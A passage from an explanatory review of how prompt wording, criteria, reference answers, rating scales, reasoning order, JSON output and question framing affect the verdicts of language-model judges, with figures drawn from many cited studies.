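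Wording mattered about as much, with kappa ranging from 0.50 to 0.72 across 42 paraphrases of the best prompt. All the prompts with aspects had described them in the same words, so a different description might have produced a larger or smaller gain than 0.21.

Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, tested untuned prompts. They asked 15 published researchers in the field and 15 language models to write three prompts each: one for yes/no verdicts, one for scores from 0 to 3 and one for choosing the better of two passages. For the 0 to 3 scores, they also tried a prompt modeled on the one used to produce Bing's relevance labels, which asks about intent and trustworthiness separately. This prompt was among the best for all three judges.

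The experts' prompts did no better than the models'. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average kappa on yes/no verdicts was 0.43 for the models' prompts and 0.27 for the experts'. On the 0 to 3 scores, both groups averaged 0.215. Results on yes/no verdicts varied far more across the experts' prompts, with a standard deviation of about 0.31 compared with 0.05, so a few very poor prompts may explain their lower average. Some prompts produced wordy replies that the researchers had to clean up, so part of the spread may come from formatting. Arabzadeh and Clarke describe the 0 to 3 scores as the most sensitive to the prompt, but for the experts' prompts with GPT-4o, their figures show the least variation on those scores.

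### Naming a criterion and defining it

Longer instructions improved agreement with people only slightly in another test. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained models on a judge model's preferences instead of people's, and looked for the judging prompt whose verdicts best matched human preferences. The table shows how often the judge, the largest PaLM 2 model, preferred the same response as a human rater.

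| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Detailed instruction | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Short instruction, reasoning before the verdict | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Short instruction, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |

The detailed instruction raised agreement with people by 1.3 points on summaries and by less than a point on harmlessness. The choice of model mattered much more. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on 62.7% of summaries, and the largest on 78.0%.

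The name of a criterion may convey most of what its definition would. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) tested criterion names with and without definitions, using eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria. Their generic prompt asked for a quality score from 1 to 5. A second prompt added only the criterion's name, such as "Logicality". A third added a definition and a description of each score, so that a story "full of absurd things" would get a 1 and one that fully obeyed common sense would get a 5.

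| Judge | Generic prompt | Name only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

The figures are average correlations with human ratings. For GPT-4 Turbo, giving the definition as well as the name barely improved the correlation. The full rubric raised it for the small Llama model and lowered it for Phi-3.

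Rubrics helped more with unusual criteria. On a set of creative stories, the average correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.273 when prompts only named the criteria to 0.340 when they included full rubrics. On the SummEval news summaries, which people had rated on familiar qualities such as fluency, it rose only from 0.369 to 0.376.

A definition also can't give a judge an ability it lacks. When the criterion was logical correctness, GPT-4's scores correlated with people's at 0.68, and Llama 3 70B's at 0.34. All the judges except GPT-4 gave mostly high scores, even to flawed solutions.

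These judges are now old, but the benefit of criteria is uneven in newer ones too. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 psychology essays from three British universities. Each model used 27 prompts, which combined three choices:

- **Criteria:** none, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
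- **Spread of marks:** no information, the usual distribution of marks, or the distribution plus a warning that models tend to bunch marks near the middle.
- **Method:** give a mark directly, assess three qualities first, or pick a grade band first and weigh the evidence for it.

The level of detail in the criteria explained 57% of the differences in error between prompts for Gemini. It had no significant effect for GPT-5.4 or Claude, for which the method mattered most. These estimates are rough because there were only 27 prompts per model, and the 57% could plausibly be anything from 29% to 78%.

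The best set-up also differed between universities. It was Gemini with the full rubric at one and Gemini with no criteria at another. Both prompts included the usual spread of marks and the warning. Their typical errors were 5.8 and 6.4 marks out of 100, compared with 7.0 for giving every essay the average mark. The worst set-ups at these universities both used Claude without criteria or information about the spread, and were off by more than 10 marks. Corsi and colleagues picked the best and worst after seeing the results on about 50 essays per university, so the gap between them would probably be smaller on new essays.

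### Worked examples

Examples often fail to bring a judge's verdicts closer to people's, even though they could show it how strictly people mark. In the test by Lee and colleagues (2023), two examples raised agreement on harmlessness but lowered it on the other two tasks. Adding eight examples to the detailed instruction lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. To check whether they had chosen poor examples, the researchers tried ten different ones on summaries, one at a time, and none produced higher agreement than the prompt without examples.

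Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had more success with GPT-4o on student essays. They added background information and three graded essays, one good, one middling and one poor. On one essay question, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's word-choice scores and human scores rose from 0.452 to 0.554. With Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 0.547 to 0.507. The background and examples were added together, so their separate effects can't be determined from this test.

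Examples probably help more when they are similar to the item being judged. The graded essays answered the same question as the essays GPT-4o was marking. Huynh and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer yes/no questions about whether a response had followed its instructions. The examples there came from other tasks with other questions, and adding them hardly changed the correlation (0.464 without them and 0.471 with them).

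Asking GPT-4o the yes/no questions separately or all in one request made a much bigger difference in that second test. When it got them all at once, its answers leaned heavily toward "yes" and the correlation was only 0.167. A single overall rating correlated better with people's overall ratings (0.536) than either version did. Splitting a judgment into parts therefore doesn't always help, although it did for relevance.

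Even very short examples may be enough to bring verdicts closer to people's. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that including a few words of example in each criterion had this effect, while having a language model expand the criteria moved verdicts further away. The researchers thought the expansions had changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria.

### Reference answers and source material

A reference solution made GPT-4 a better judge in the math test by Zheng and colleagues. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, asked whether references also help when many answers are acceptable. They had 11 open models choose the better of two responses in five datasets with human verdicts. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of these judges, wrote most of the references.

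The judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% of the time with one. The gain depended on the instructions that accompanied the reference. The prompt that reached 79.1% instructed the judge to check facts against the reference and compare how closely each response matched it. Two older prompts that included a reference but gave little guidance on using it reached only 74.0% and 74.8%.

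A judge that has to find errors may need the source material rather than detailed criteria or examples. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the researchers also showed it the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a price range.

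On a collection of claims with known sources, showing the judges the source raised the balanced accuracy of all three from below 0.59 to above 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items a judge catches and the share of good items it passes, so chance is 0.5. On news summaries, a correct reference summary did not substitute for the source article. A judge given only the reference scored 0.552, compared with 0.565 for a judge given neither.

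Adding the reference summary to the article was also harmful, removing 82% of the gain in precision (the share of complaints that point to real errors) that the article had brought. A summary leaves out most of the article, so the judge may have treated correct details as errors because the reference didn't mention them. The judges in the study by Shi and colleagues had an easier task in this respect, because they only had to choose between two responses, and similarity to a good answer is a reasonable guide to which is better.

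References also help only if the judge follows them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade by the reference, so an answer that matched the wrong reference should count as correct. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen3 30B's accuracy fell to 49.3% without reasoning and to 85.2% with it. The newer reasoning models mostly follow the reference, but an older judge may reject correct answers if the facts have changed since it was trained.

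### Whether the judge applies the criteria

A judge may also fail to apply the criteria in its prompt. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the criteria for judging medical answers without changing the answers. Qwen2.5 7B, a small and fairly old model, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another.

Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right. For example, if a criterion asks for the correct dose and its reversal asks for an incorrect one, an answer that mentions no dose fails both. Some of the reversed criteria may also be faulty, since another small model wrote them, though the researchers checked them manually. Even so, these rates are very low for a judge that is supposed to follow the rubric.

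Newer models can have trouble with negation too. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a criterion that a response meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response made up of such questions should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna also passed the response. A developer could avoid this by asking whether the response contains a follow-up question and reversing the answer in code.

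Rules with exceptions cause similar problems. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a judge looked for communication skills in job ads. Under one rule, a single mention of mentoring counted only if the ad elaborated on it or gave other signs of communication. The judge applied this rule inconsistently.

### Clearer criteria with the wrong meaning

If several model judges disagree about a criterion, the criterion may be unclear, and a developer might try to fix it without collecting human ratings. Han and Kim tested this approach with five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They split each rubric into clauses, found the clauses that caused the most disagreement, and had Opus 5.5 rewrite them.

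On SummEval, the judges' agreement with one another rose from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646 after the rewrites. Their agreement with the experts did not detectably change, with a rank correlation of 0.501 before and 0.494 after. On two other datasets, the rewrites had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

Suppose "relevant" could mean that a summary covers the main points or that it leaves out the minor ones. A rewrite could lead all five judges to use the first meaning when the experts had used the second. The judges' verdicts don't show which meaning the experts used, so the developer has to check human ratings or the instructions the experts received.

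Rubrics that seem to measure the same thing can produce very different scores. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) scored 199 hints from an assistant with both an earlier project's judging prompt and a reconstruction of that prompt based on the project's published definitions. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.127. Hints that the assistant wrote without access to its memory scored higher under the reconstruction, but human evaluators favored those it wrote with access.

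### How criteria change during grading

Even the people who set the standard may not know it before they start grading. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine developers build automatic checks for a system that picked out well-known names in tweets. As the developers graded outputs, they added criteria for failures they hadn't expected and reinterpreted existing ones. The researchers call this criteria drift.

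Two developers at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those that listed mostly proper nouns. Another developer was unsure whether the system should be allowed to list "Nike" when the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

The standards behind the human grades also drift. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. If a developer tunes a judge to match such grades, the judge will follow a standard that the grader no longer holds. Reviewing the early grades would help, but it may take several rounds. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which newly checked cases lead to a revised prompt, which then exposes further failures.

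Suppose a developer wants a judge to accept helpful answers to household questions, and a user asks, "Can I eat rice that I left out overnight?" One answer is true and relevant, so a judge could reasonably call it helpful, but it doesn't tell the user what to do. The developer therefore replaces "helpful" with a test anyone can check: does the answer say whether to eat the rice?

| Answer | Is it helpful? | Does it say whether to eat the rice? | Does it say not to eat the rice? |
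|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooked rice can carry bacteria whose toxin survives reheating." | Probably accept | Reject | Reject |
| "Yes, just fry it until it's hot." | Probably reject | Accept | Reject |
| "No, throw it out." | Could go either way | Accept | Accept |

The new test changes the first verdict as the developer wanted, but it also accepts the second answer, which is dangerous advice that the vague criterion would probably have rejected. The developer notices this only when the second answer arrives, and then writes the stricter test in the last column. The third answer raises the question of whether a good answer should also give a reason.

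The last test is easy to apply, but it works for only one question. A developer with a thousand questions would need a thousand such tests, or a more general rule that leaves more to the judge. HealthBench, the medical benchmark that Bagaria and colleagues used, has criteria that clinicians wrote for each conversation.

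## What does the output format do to a judgment?

Developers often choose an output format to suit the program that reads the reply, but the format can also change the verdict. Two judging prompts with the same criteria can produce different verdicts if one asks for a number from 0 to 5 and the other for a number from 0 to 100, or if only one asks for reasons.

### Choosing a rating scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate 150 items on the same three scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100). The items came from six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, news summaries and chat answers. Raters could use fractions on every scale.

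The researchers compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation (ICC). This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

Rater variance grows when one rater scores everything higher than the other, so a constant offset lowers the ICC but not an ordinary correlation. In the earlier example, a judge gives 3, 4 and 5 to three essays that people gave 2, 3 and 4. The item variance is 1, the rater variance is 0.5 and the residual variance is 0, so the ICC is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

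| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0 to 5 scale has only a small lead over 0 to 100. Three of the six models agreed best with people on 0 to 5, two on 0 to 100, and one tied. On individual benchmarks, the best scale was 0 to 100 for sentence similarity and 0 to 10 for chat answers, though each benchmark supplied only 25 items. The poor result for 0 to 10 is more consistent across models, five of which agreed least with people on that scale. The students also agreed slightly less with one another on it, which may partly explain the result.

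The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. On the 0 to 5 scale, the models' scores differed from the human average by about 10% of the range for both news summaries and sentence similarity, but the ICC was 0.582 for the summaries and 0.905 for sentence similarity. The ICC across all six benchmarks can therefore be high even when agreement is weak on items of similar quality.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a slight advantage for finer scales when language models rated sentiment and toxicity. Human participants rated everything from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the models' scores to that scale. The models' average error was 0.44 points when they used the 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 scales, compared with 0.55 for the 1 to 7 and −3 to 3 scales. The examples in the prompts showed whole numbers on every scale except 0 to 1. If people's average rating is 3.4, a model that gives whole numbers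 from 1 to 7 will miss by at least 0.4, while a model using 0 to 100 can come very close.

Li and colleagues let a judge give in-between scores such as 3.4 on any scale, which removed this advantage. The two results are compatible if judges benefit from in-between scores but not from larger numbers. The inflated toxicity ratings on the −3 to 3 scale also made the coarser scales look worse.

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested 16 rating scales that differed in the number of points, whether they allowed fractions, and whether they included negative numbers. They converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and divided it into thirds. Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about 0.10 on average and put about 20% of texts in a different third. That share was 8% to 10% for sentiment, 13% to 15% for political leaning and 29% to 40% for toxicity. Adding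 a detailed rubric made almost no difference.

Some of this movement comes from rounding. A score of 0.3 is in the low third, but the nearest value on a three-point scale is 0.5, which is in the middle third. The models also sampled their replies, so random variation between repeats probably contributed.

For toxicity, Jo and colleagues found a more specific cause: models seemed to use 0 to mean "not toxic" even on scales with negative numbers. A harmless comment rated 0 gets the lowest score on a scale from 0 to 10, but on a scale from −5 to 5 the same 0 is the midpoint and converts to 0.5, or "moderately toxic". Negative numbers also affected people's answers in a 1991 survey experiment that Jo and colleagues cite. Respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. Toxicity can be absent but has no opposite, so a scale that starts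 at zero suits it better.

### Reasons before or after the verdict

A model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. If a reply begins "Reject, because the answer gives no temperature", the model wrote "Reject" before the reason, so the reason can't have influenced the verdict, although both may come from the same features of the answer. If the model writes the reason first, it can affect the verdict.

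Whether a model gives its reasons before or after its score can change the score a lot. In *LLM as a Scorer*, a 2024 study of dialogue evaluation, an early version of GPT-4 scored 25 sets of dialogues and replied in JSON, a structured format. The average score was 5.34 when the reasons came first and 3.26 when the score came first, even though the reasons were similar. The averages alone don't show which order was closer to human judgment.

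*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) compared ChatGPT's ratings with people's. Asking for an analysis before the rating, or an explanation after it, gave correlations at least comparable to those from asking for the rating alone. The request for an explanation could affect the rating because it is in the prompt, even though the explanation itself comes too late to improve it.

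Later tests found that writing reasons first can make scores less accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and three small open models on pairs of responses for which the preferred response was known. When the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, leaving out the reasons improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. When the judges scored responses one at a time on the main benchmark, GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points, while the small models gained 6.6 to 10.6.

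*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) also reports that its judge, an open model with 32 billion parameters, agreed better with people when it gave its score before its explanation. This order let the researchers stop the reply early, cutting it from about 150 tokens to 10.

Reasons seem to help more when a judge chooses between two responses. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, Prometheus 2, a small model trained for judging, picked the response that people preferred 75.4% of the time when it gave reasons and 33.4% when it didn't. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing reasons usually made judges worse on easier items. On harder items, weaker judges often became much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly.

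Many current models write hidden reasoning before the visible reply, so a verdict can draw on that reasoning even if the reply begins with "Reject". The order of the visible parts should therefore matter less for these models, and results from GPT-4o or small open models may not carry over to them. More hidden reasoning doesn't necessarily help, as the exam test by Vaugrante and Hagendorff showed.

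### JSON and constrained decoding

Programs that collect verdicts often require JSON, a notation that labels each part of a reply. A judge's reply might be {"explanation": "The answer gives no temperature.", "answer": "reject"}. When the explanation field comes first, the judge writes its reasons before its verdict.

Models don't always follow formatting instructions. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, asked 37 models for verdicts in several formats. Most could include valid JSON somewhere in the reply, but only a few consistently returned JSON with nothing around it. The models were also inconsistent about putting the verdict at the end when told to. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets, so the researchers wrote a more forgiving program to read its replies. With a stricter program, these formatting errors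 would have counted against the model's judgment.

Constrained decoding prevents such errors by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the format and dividing the probability among the remaining tokens. Suppose a model is about to work through a problem and gives "First" a probability of 0.9 and an opening brace a probability of 0.02. If the reply has to start with a brace, the software blocks "First", and the model must begin the JSON without first working through the problem.

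Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that format requirements could reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks, while accuracy on classification tasks stayed the same or improved. Three studies from 2026 differ on the size and cause of the loss.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of the loss in accuracy to the prompt's request for a format. They gave six open models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in JSON and three other formats. The models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with free replies, when the prompt only asked for a format, and between 2.3 and 8.7 when the software also enforced it. Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, did slightly better when the prompt asked for a format. Hidden reasoning was off in all these tests.

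In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that the same Haiku model's accuracy on the hardest level of a set of competition problems fell from 88.7% with free reasoning to 52.5% with JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 89.3% to 88.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, but that difference is only seven problems out of 133.

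Much of Haiku's loss came from a limit on the length of replies. Fan's JSON prompt required separate fields for understanding the problem, listing known values, choosing an approach and checking each step, and many replies reached the limit before they were finished. When Fan asked for the same details in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 80.7%. But the limit can't explain everything, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when it had enough space to finish.

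In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) used 200 grade-school mathematics problems to test the effect of requesting JSON separately from the effect of enforcing it, again with hidden reasoning off.

| Model | Free reply | JSON on request | JSON with constrained decoding | Cost of the constraint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 |
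| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 |

Most of the loss here came from the constraint, and the request made two models more accurate. Length limits had also affected Verma's first attempt. Hidden reasoning was on by mistake, so Qwen's free replies often reached the limit before giving an answer, and its accuracy appeared to be 27.2%.

The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the disagreement. Asking for JSON lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 9.1 points on the competition mathematics in *The Format Tax* but improved its results on Verma's easier problems. Fan also found that JSON had only small effects on results for grade-school problems. The prompts differed too, and Fan's long list of required fields may have been much harder for Haiku to handle than the formats Lee and colleagues used.

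A more general explanation is that a format reduces accuracy when it leaves too little room for the reasoning the model needs. Fan tested GPT-4o-mini on the hard problems in several formats. It solved 60% with free reasoning, 51% when the reply only had to be valid JSON, and 34% with the long list of fields. It solved 10% when it had to answer through a function call, which left no room for reasoning. When the function call was optional, the model usually didn't call the function and solved 57%.

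If this explanation is right, asking for JSON does harm when it makes the model write less reasoning, and constrained decoding does harm when it blocks reasoning that the model would have written outside the JSON. Which does more harm would depend on the model and the required fields. Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same problems and fields, with plenty of room for reasoning, and comparing a request for JSON with constrained decoding.

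In both *The Format Tax* and Fan's study, models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned freely first and then converted their answers to JSON. In one of Fan's tests, this method raised Haiku's accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for free reasoning alone.

These results all come from problem-solving tasks, and none measures agreement with people's judgments. A judge that rates the tone of a sentence probably needs little reasoning, so the output format is likely to reduce its accuracy less. The judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested graded the exam answers accurately even though they gave all their verdicts in JSON, but the study had no free-text replies for comparison. A judge checking a difficult proof without a reference answer needs to work through it, so it could lose accuracy as the models above did.

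### One score or a weighted average

A single score hides how close the model was to giving a different one. G-Eval, the 2023 method for rating summaries, instead used the probability of every possible score s:

weighted score = sum of s × P(s)

Suppose a judge gives a summary a 2 with probability 0.1, a 3 with probability 0.3 and a 4 with probability 0.6. The most probable score is 4, but the weighted score is 0.2 + 0.9 + 2.4 = 3.5. If the judge gives another summary a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, the most probable score is also 4, but the weighted score is 4.4.

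The probabilities of the scores may add up to less than 1 because the model could also begin its reply with a word. Dividing each probability by their total corrects for this. For Narayanan's judges, the total was already practically 1.

The same method works for a yes/no verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 for one answer and 0.99 for another would accept both, but the probabilities show that it only narrowly accepted the first.

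Wang, Zhang and Choi found that averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than taking the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. They tested GPT-4o on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. When the model scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 9 without giving reasons, using the weighted average raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%.

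Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. In 17% of pairs, both responses had the same most probable score, and a tie counted as half right. On those pairs, the weighted average was right 72% of the time. That adds about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50) = 0.037, or 3.7 of the 4 points. We therefore expect less benefit when a developer compares responses of clearly different quality.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports mixed results for weighted scores with a much larger open model, Qwen3 235B. Weighted scores raised agreement with people from 60.4% to 62.7% and accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench from 69.8% to 74.4%, but lowered the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.70 to 0.67.

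Asking the judge for reasons before the score makes the weighted average less useful. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, it reduced the typical spread of the probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039, with the full range of scores set to 1. Once the model has written an argument for a 4, it may give almost all the probability to 4, even if it could just as easily have written an argument for a 3. Running the judge several times and averaging the scores would include some of those other arguments, but would take more compute.

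Developers also need access to the probabilities. The commercial service that *Auditing the Judge* examined shows them only for the 20 most probable tokens, which may leave out some scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Scoring one item or choosing between two

A judge can give one response a higher score and then prefer the other in a direct comparison. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found that GPT-4o's scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its choices for 27.95% of pairs. They also counted a pair as a conflict if the scores were equal but the judge chose a winner, so part of the problem was that a five-point scale can't express small differences. Using a 100-point scale and weighted scores reduced the conflicts to 22.60% of pairs.

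The method that agrees better with people varies by judge. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench when it chose between two responses and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores, reaching 79.3% compared with at most 74.2% when choosing. The researchers suggest that only a stronger judge can make good use of seeing both responses together.

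A direct comparison can also produce a winner when the answers differ little. Yagubyan's two judges chose winners even though, when they scored the answers separately, the scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Neither judge's scores showed a significant overall difference between the two sets of answers.

The prompt may encourage a judge to pick a winner between nearly equal responses. One comparison prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) requires the judge to choose unless the responses are "truly indistinguishable". A developer who wants to know whether a new system is noticeably better could make ties easier to declare, or repeat the comparison to see whether the same response keeps winning.

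Choices can also be inconsistent across more than two responses. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which can't happen when each response gets a single score. Wang, Song and colleagues found that a judge more often called A and B equal and B and C equal, but preferred A to C. This second pattern isn't always a mistake, because the differences between A and B and between B and C may each be too small to notice, while the difference between A and C is large enough.

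Some of the ties came from how the researchers combined verdicts. They showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. With this method and GPT-4o as the judge, 24.33% of groups of five responses contained an inconsistency. Adding up each verdict's probabilities across the two orders and choosing the most probable verdict reduced this to 6.01%. It also raised agreement with human-checked preferences from 78.67% to 81.51%.

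## Does the form of the question decide the answer?

A developer who wants to filter out toxic comments can ask a judge whether a comment is toxic or whether it is non-toxic. A judge that answers "yes" to one question should answer "no" to the other. JudgeSense leaves out reversed questions like these, but they make a useful test because a judge that gives the same answer to both must be wrong about one, and developers can detect this without human labels.

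In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges such pairs of questions. The judges decided whether answers were truthful, whether texts were toxic, whether sentences were grammatical, and whether replies to harmful requests contained usable guidance (jailbreak detection). Each judge wrote a one-sentence reason before its verdict. The table shows how often some of the judges gave the same reply to both questions.

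| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% |

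A judge that tossed a coin would contradict itself 50% of the time, and one that overlooked the negation would do so every time. Qwen 2.5 14B may have overlooked the "non-" on toxicity, where the smaller 7B version contradicted itself on only 5.7% of texts. GPT-5-mini had the lowest average contradiction rate, 5.69%. When the researchers ran it three times on identical prompts, its verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items, so random variation between runs explains little of its inconsistency.

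Across all 14 judges, contradictions were most common on jailbreaks (25.5%) and truthfulness (25.1%), and less common on toxicity (17.6%) and grammar (17.0%). The weakest judges raise these averages considerably. The four OpenAI models had rates of 9.8% on jailbreaks and 3.6% on toxicity.

A judge can contradict itself by answering "yes" to two opposite questions or "no" to both. The Llama models tended toward "yes" and the OpenAI models toward "no", while the Qwen models showed no shared tendency. The published rates imply that about four fifths of GPT-5's contradictions were two "no" answers, and about four fifths of Llama 3.3 70B's were two "yes" answers. In a safety filter, a judge that leans toward "no" will tend to pass borderline responses if the developer asks whether they are harmful, and to block them if the developer asks whether they are safe.

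Writing a reason first didn't prevent the contradictions. In one case, GPT-5 judged a response about designing a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. It answered "yes" when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, citing the specific design elements. It also answered "yes" when asked whether the response avoided such guidance, calling the description generic.

### Questions that aren't exact opposites

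Some of these contradictions may be reasonable. A response that gives half of a harmful plan arguably neither provides concrete guidance nor avoids it, and a judge might call the answer "I have no comment" neither truthful nor untruthful. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) describes a clearer case. A model contradicts itself if it agrees with both "They should do it" and "They should not do it", but it can coherently reject both if it considers the act permissible but not required.

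How a question expresses negation also matters. In an example from *FramingQA* (2026), a model sorting legal questions by topic answered "yes" to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" The second version negates the claim and also invites agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) raises the same concern about questions that begin "Is it not correct that", and uses "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" as a more neutral pair.

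A "yes" to a negative question can be ambiguous. If the question is "Is the plan not safe?", "yes" usually means that the plan is safe in English, but that it is not safe in Japanese. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that models' use of "yes" after a negated adjective followed the English pattern 97% of the time in English and 21% in Chinese. A developer who asks for a full sentence can tell whether the model's judgment changed or only its use of "yes".

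### Saying "no" and doing nothing

You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Answering "no" to both is inconsistent, because the first "no" means staying on the call and the second means leaving it.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people on questions like these. One set of dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, switching between "yes" and "no" versions of these dilemmas moved people's decisions by 4.6 percentage points on average. It moved the four models' decisions by 9.8 to 33.7 points, and the models tended toward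 "no".

The models also showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people do. When helping others required action, the models and people both chose to help roughly half the time. When helping only required carrying on as before, the models chose to help 99.25% of the time, while people still did so about half the time.

Both biases may come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that Cheung and colleagues found them in the chat version of Llama 3.1 but not in the version without that training. A third version, trained on data from psychology experiments, didn't have them either. This comparison covers one family of models, so other developers' training may have different effects.

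A preference for "no" can look like a preference for inaction. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend is ready to kill an injured deer to end its pain. In the first version, the friend will act only if you say so, and in the second, the friend will go ahead unless you stop them. Answering "no" both times means you don't intervene, so the deer suffers in the first version and dies quickly in the second. The share of dilemmas answered "no" in both versions ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

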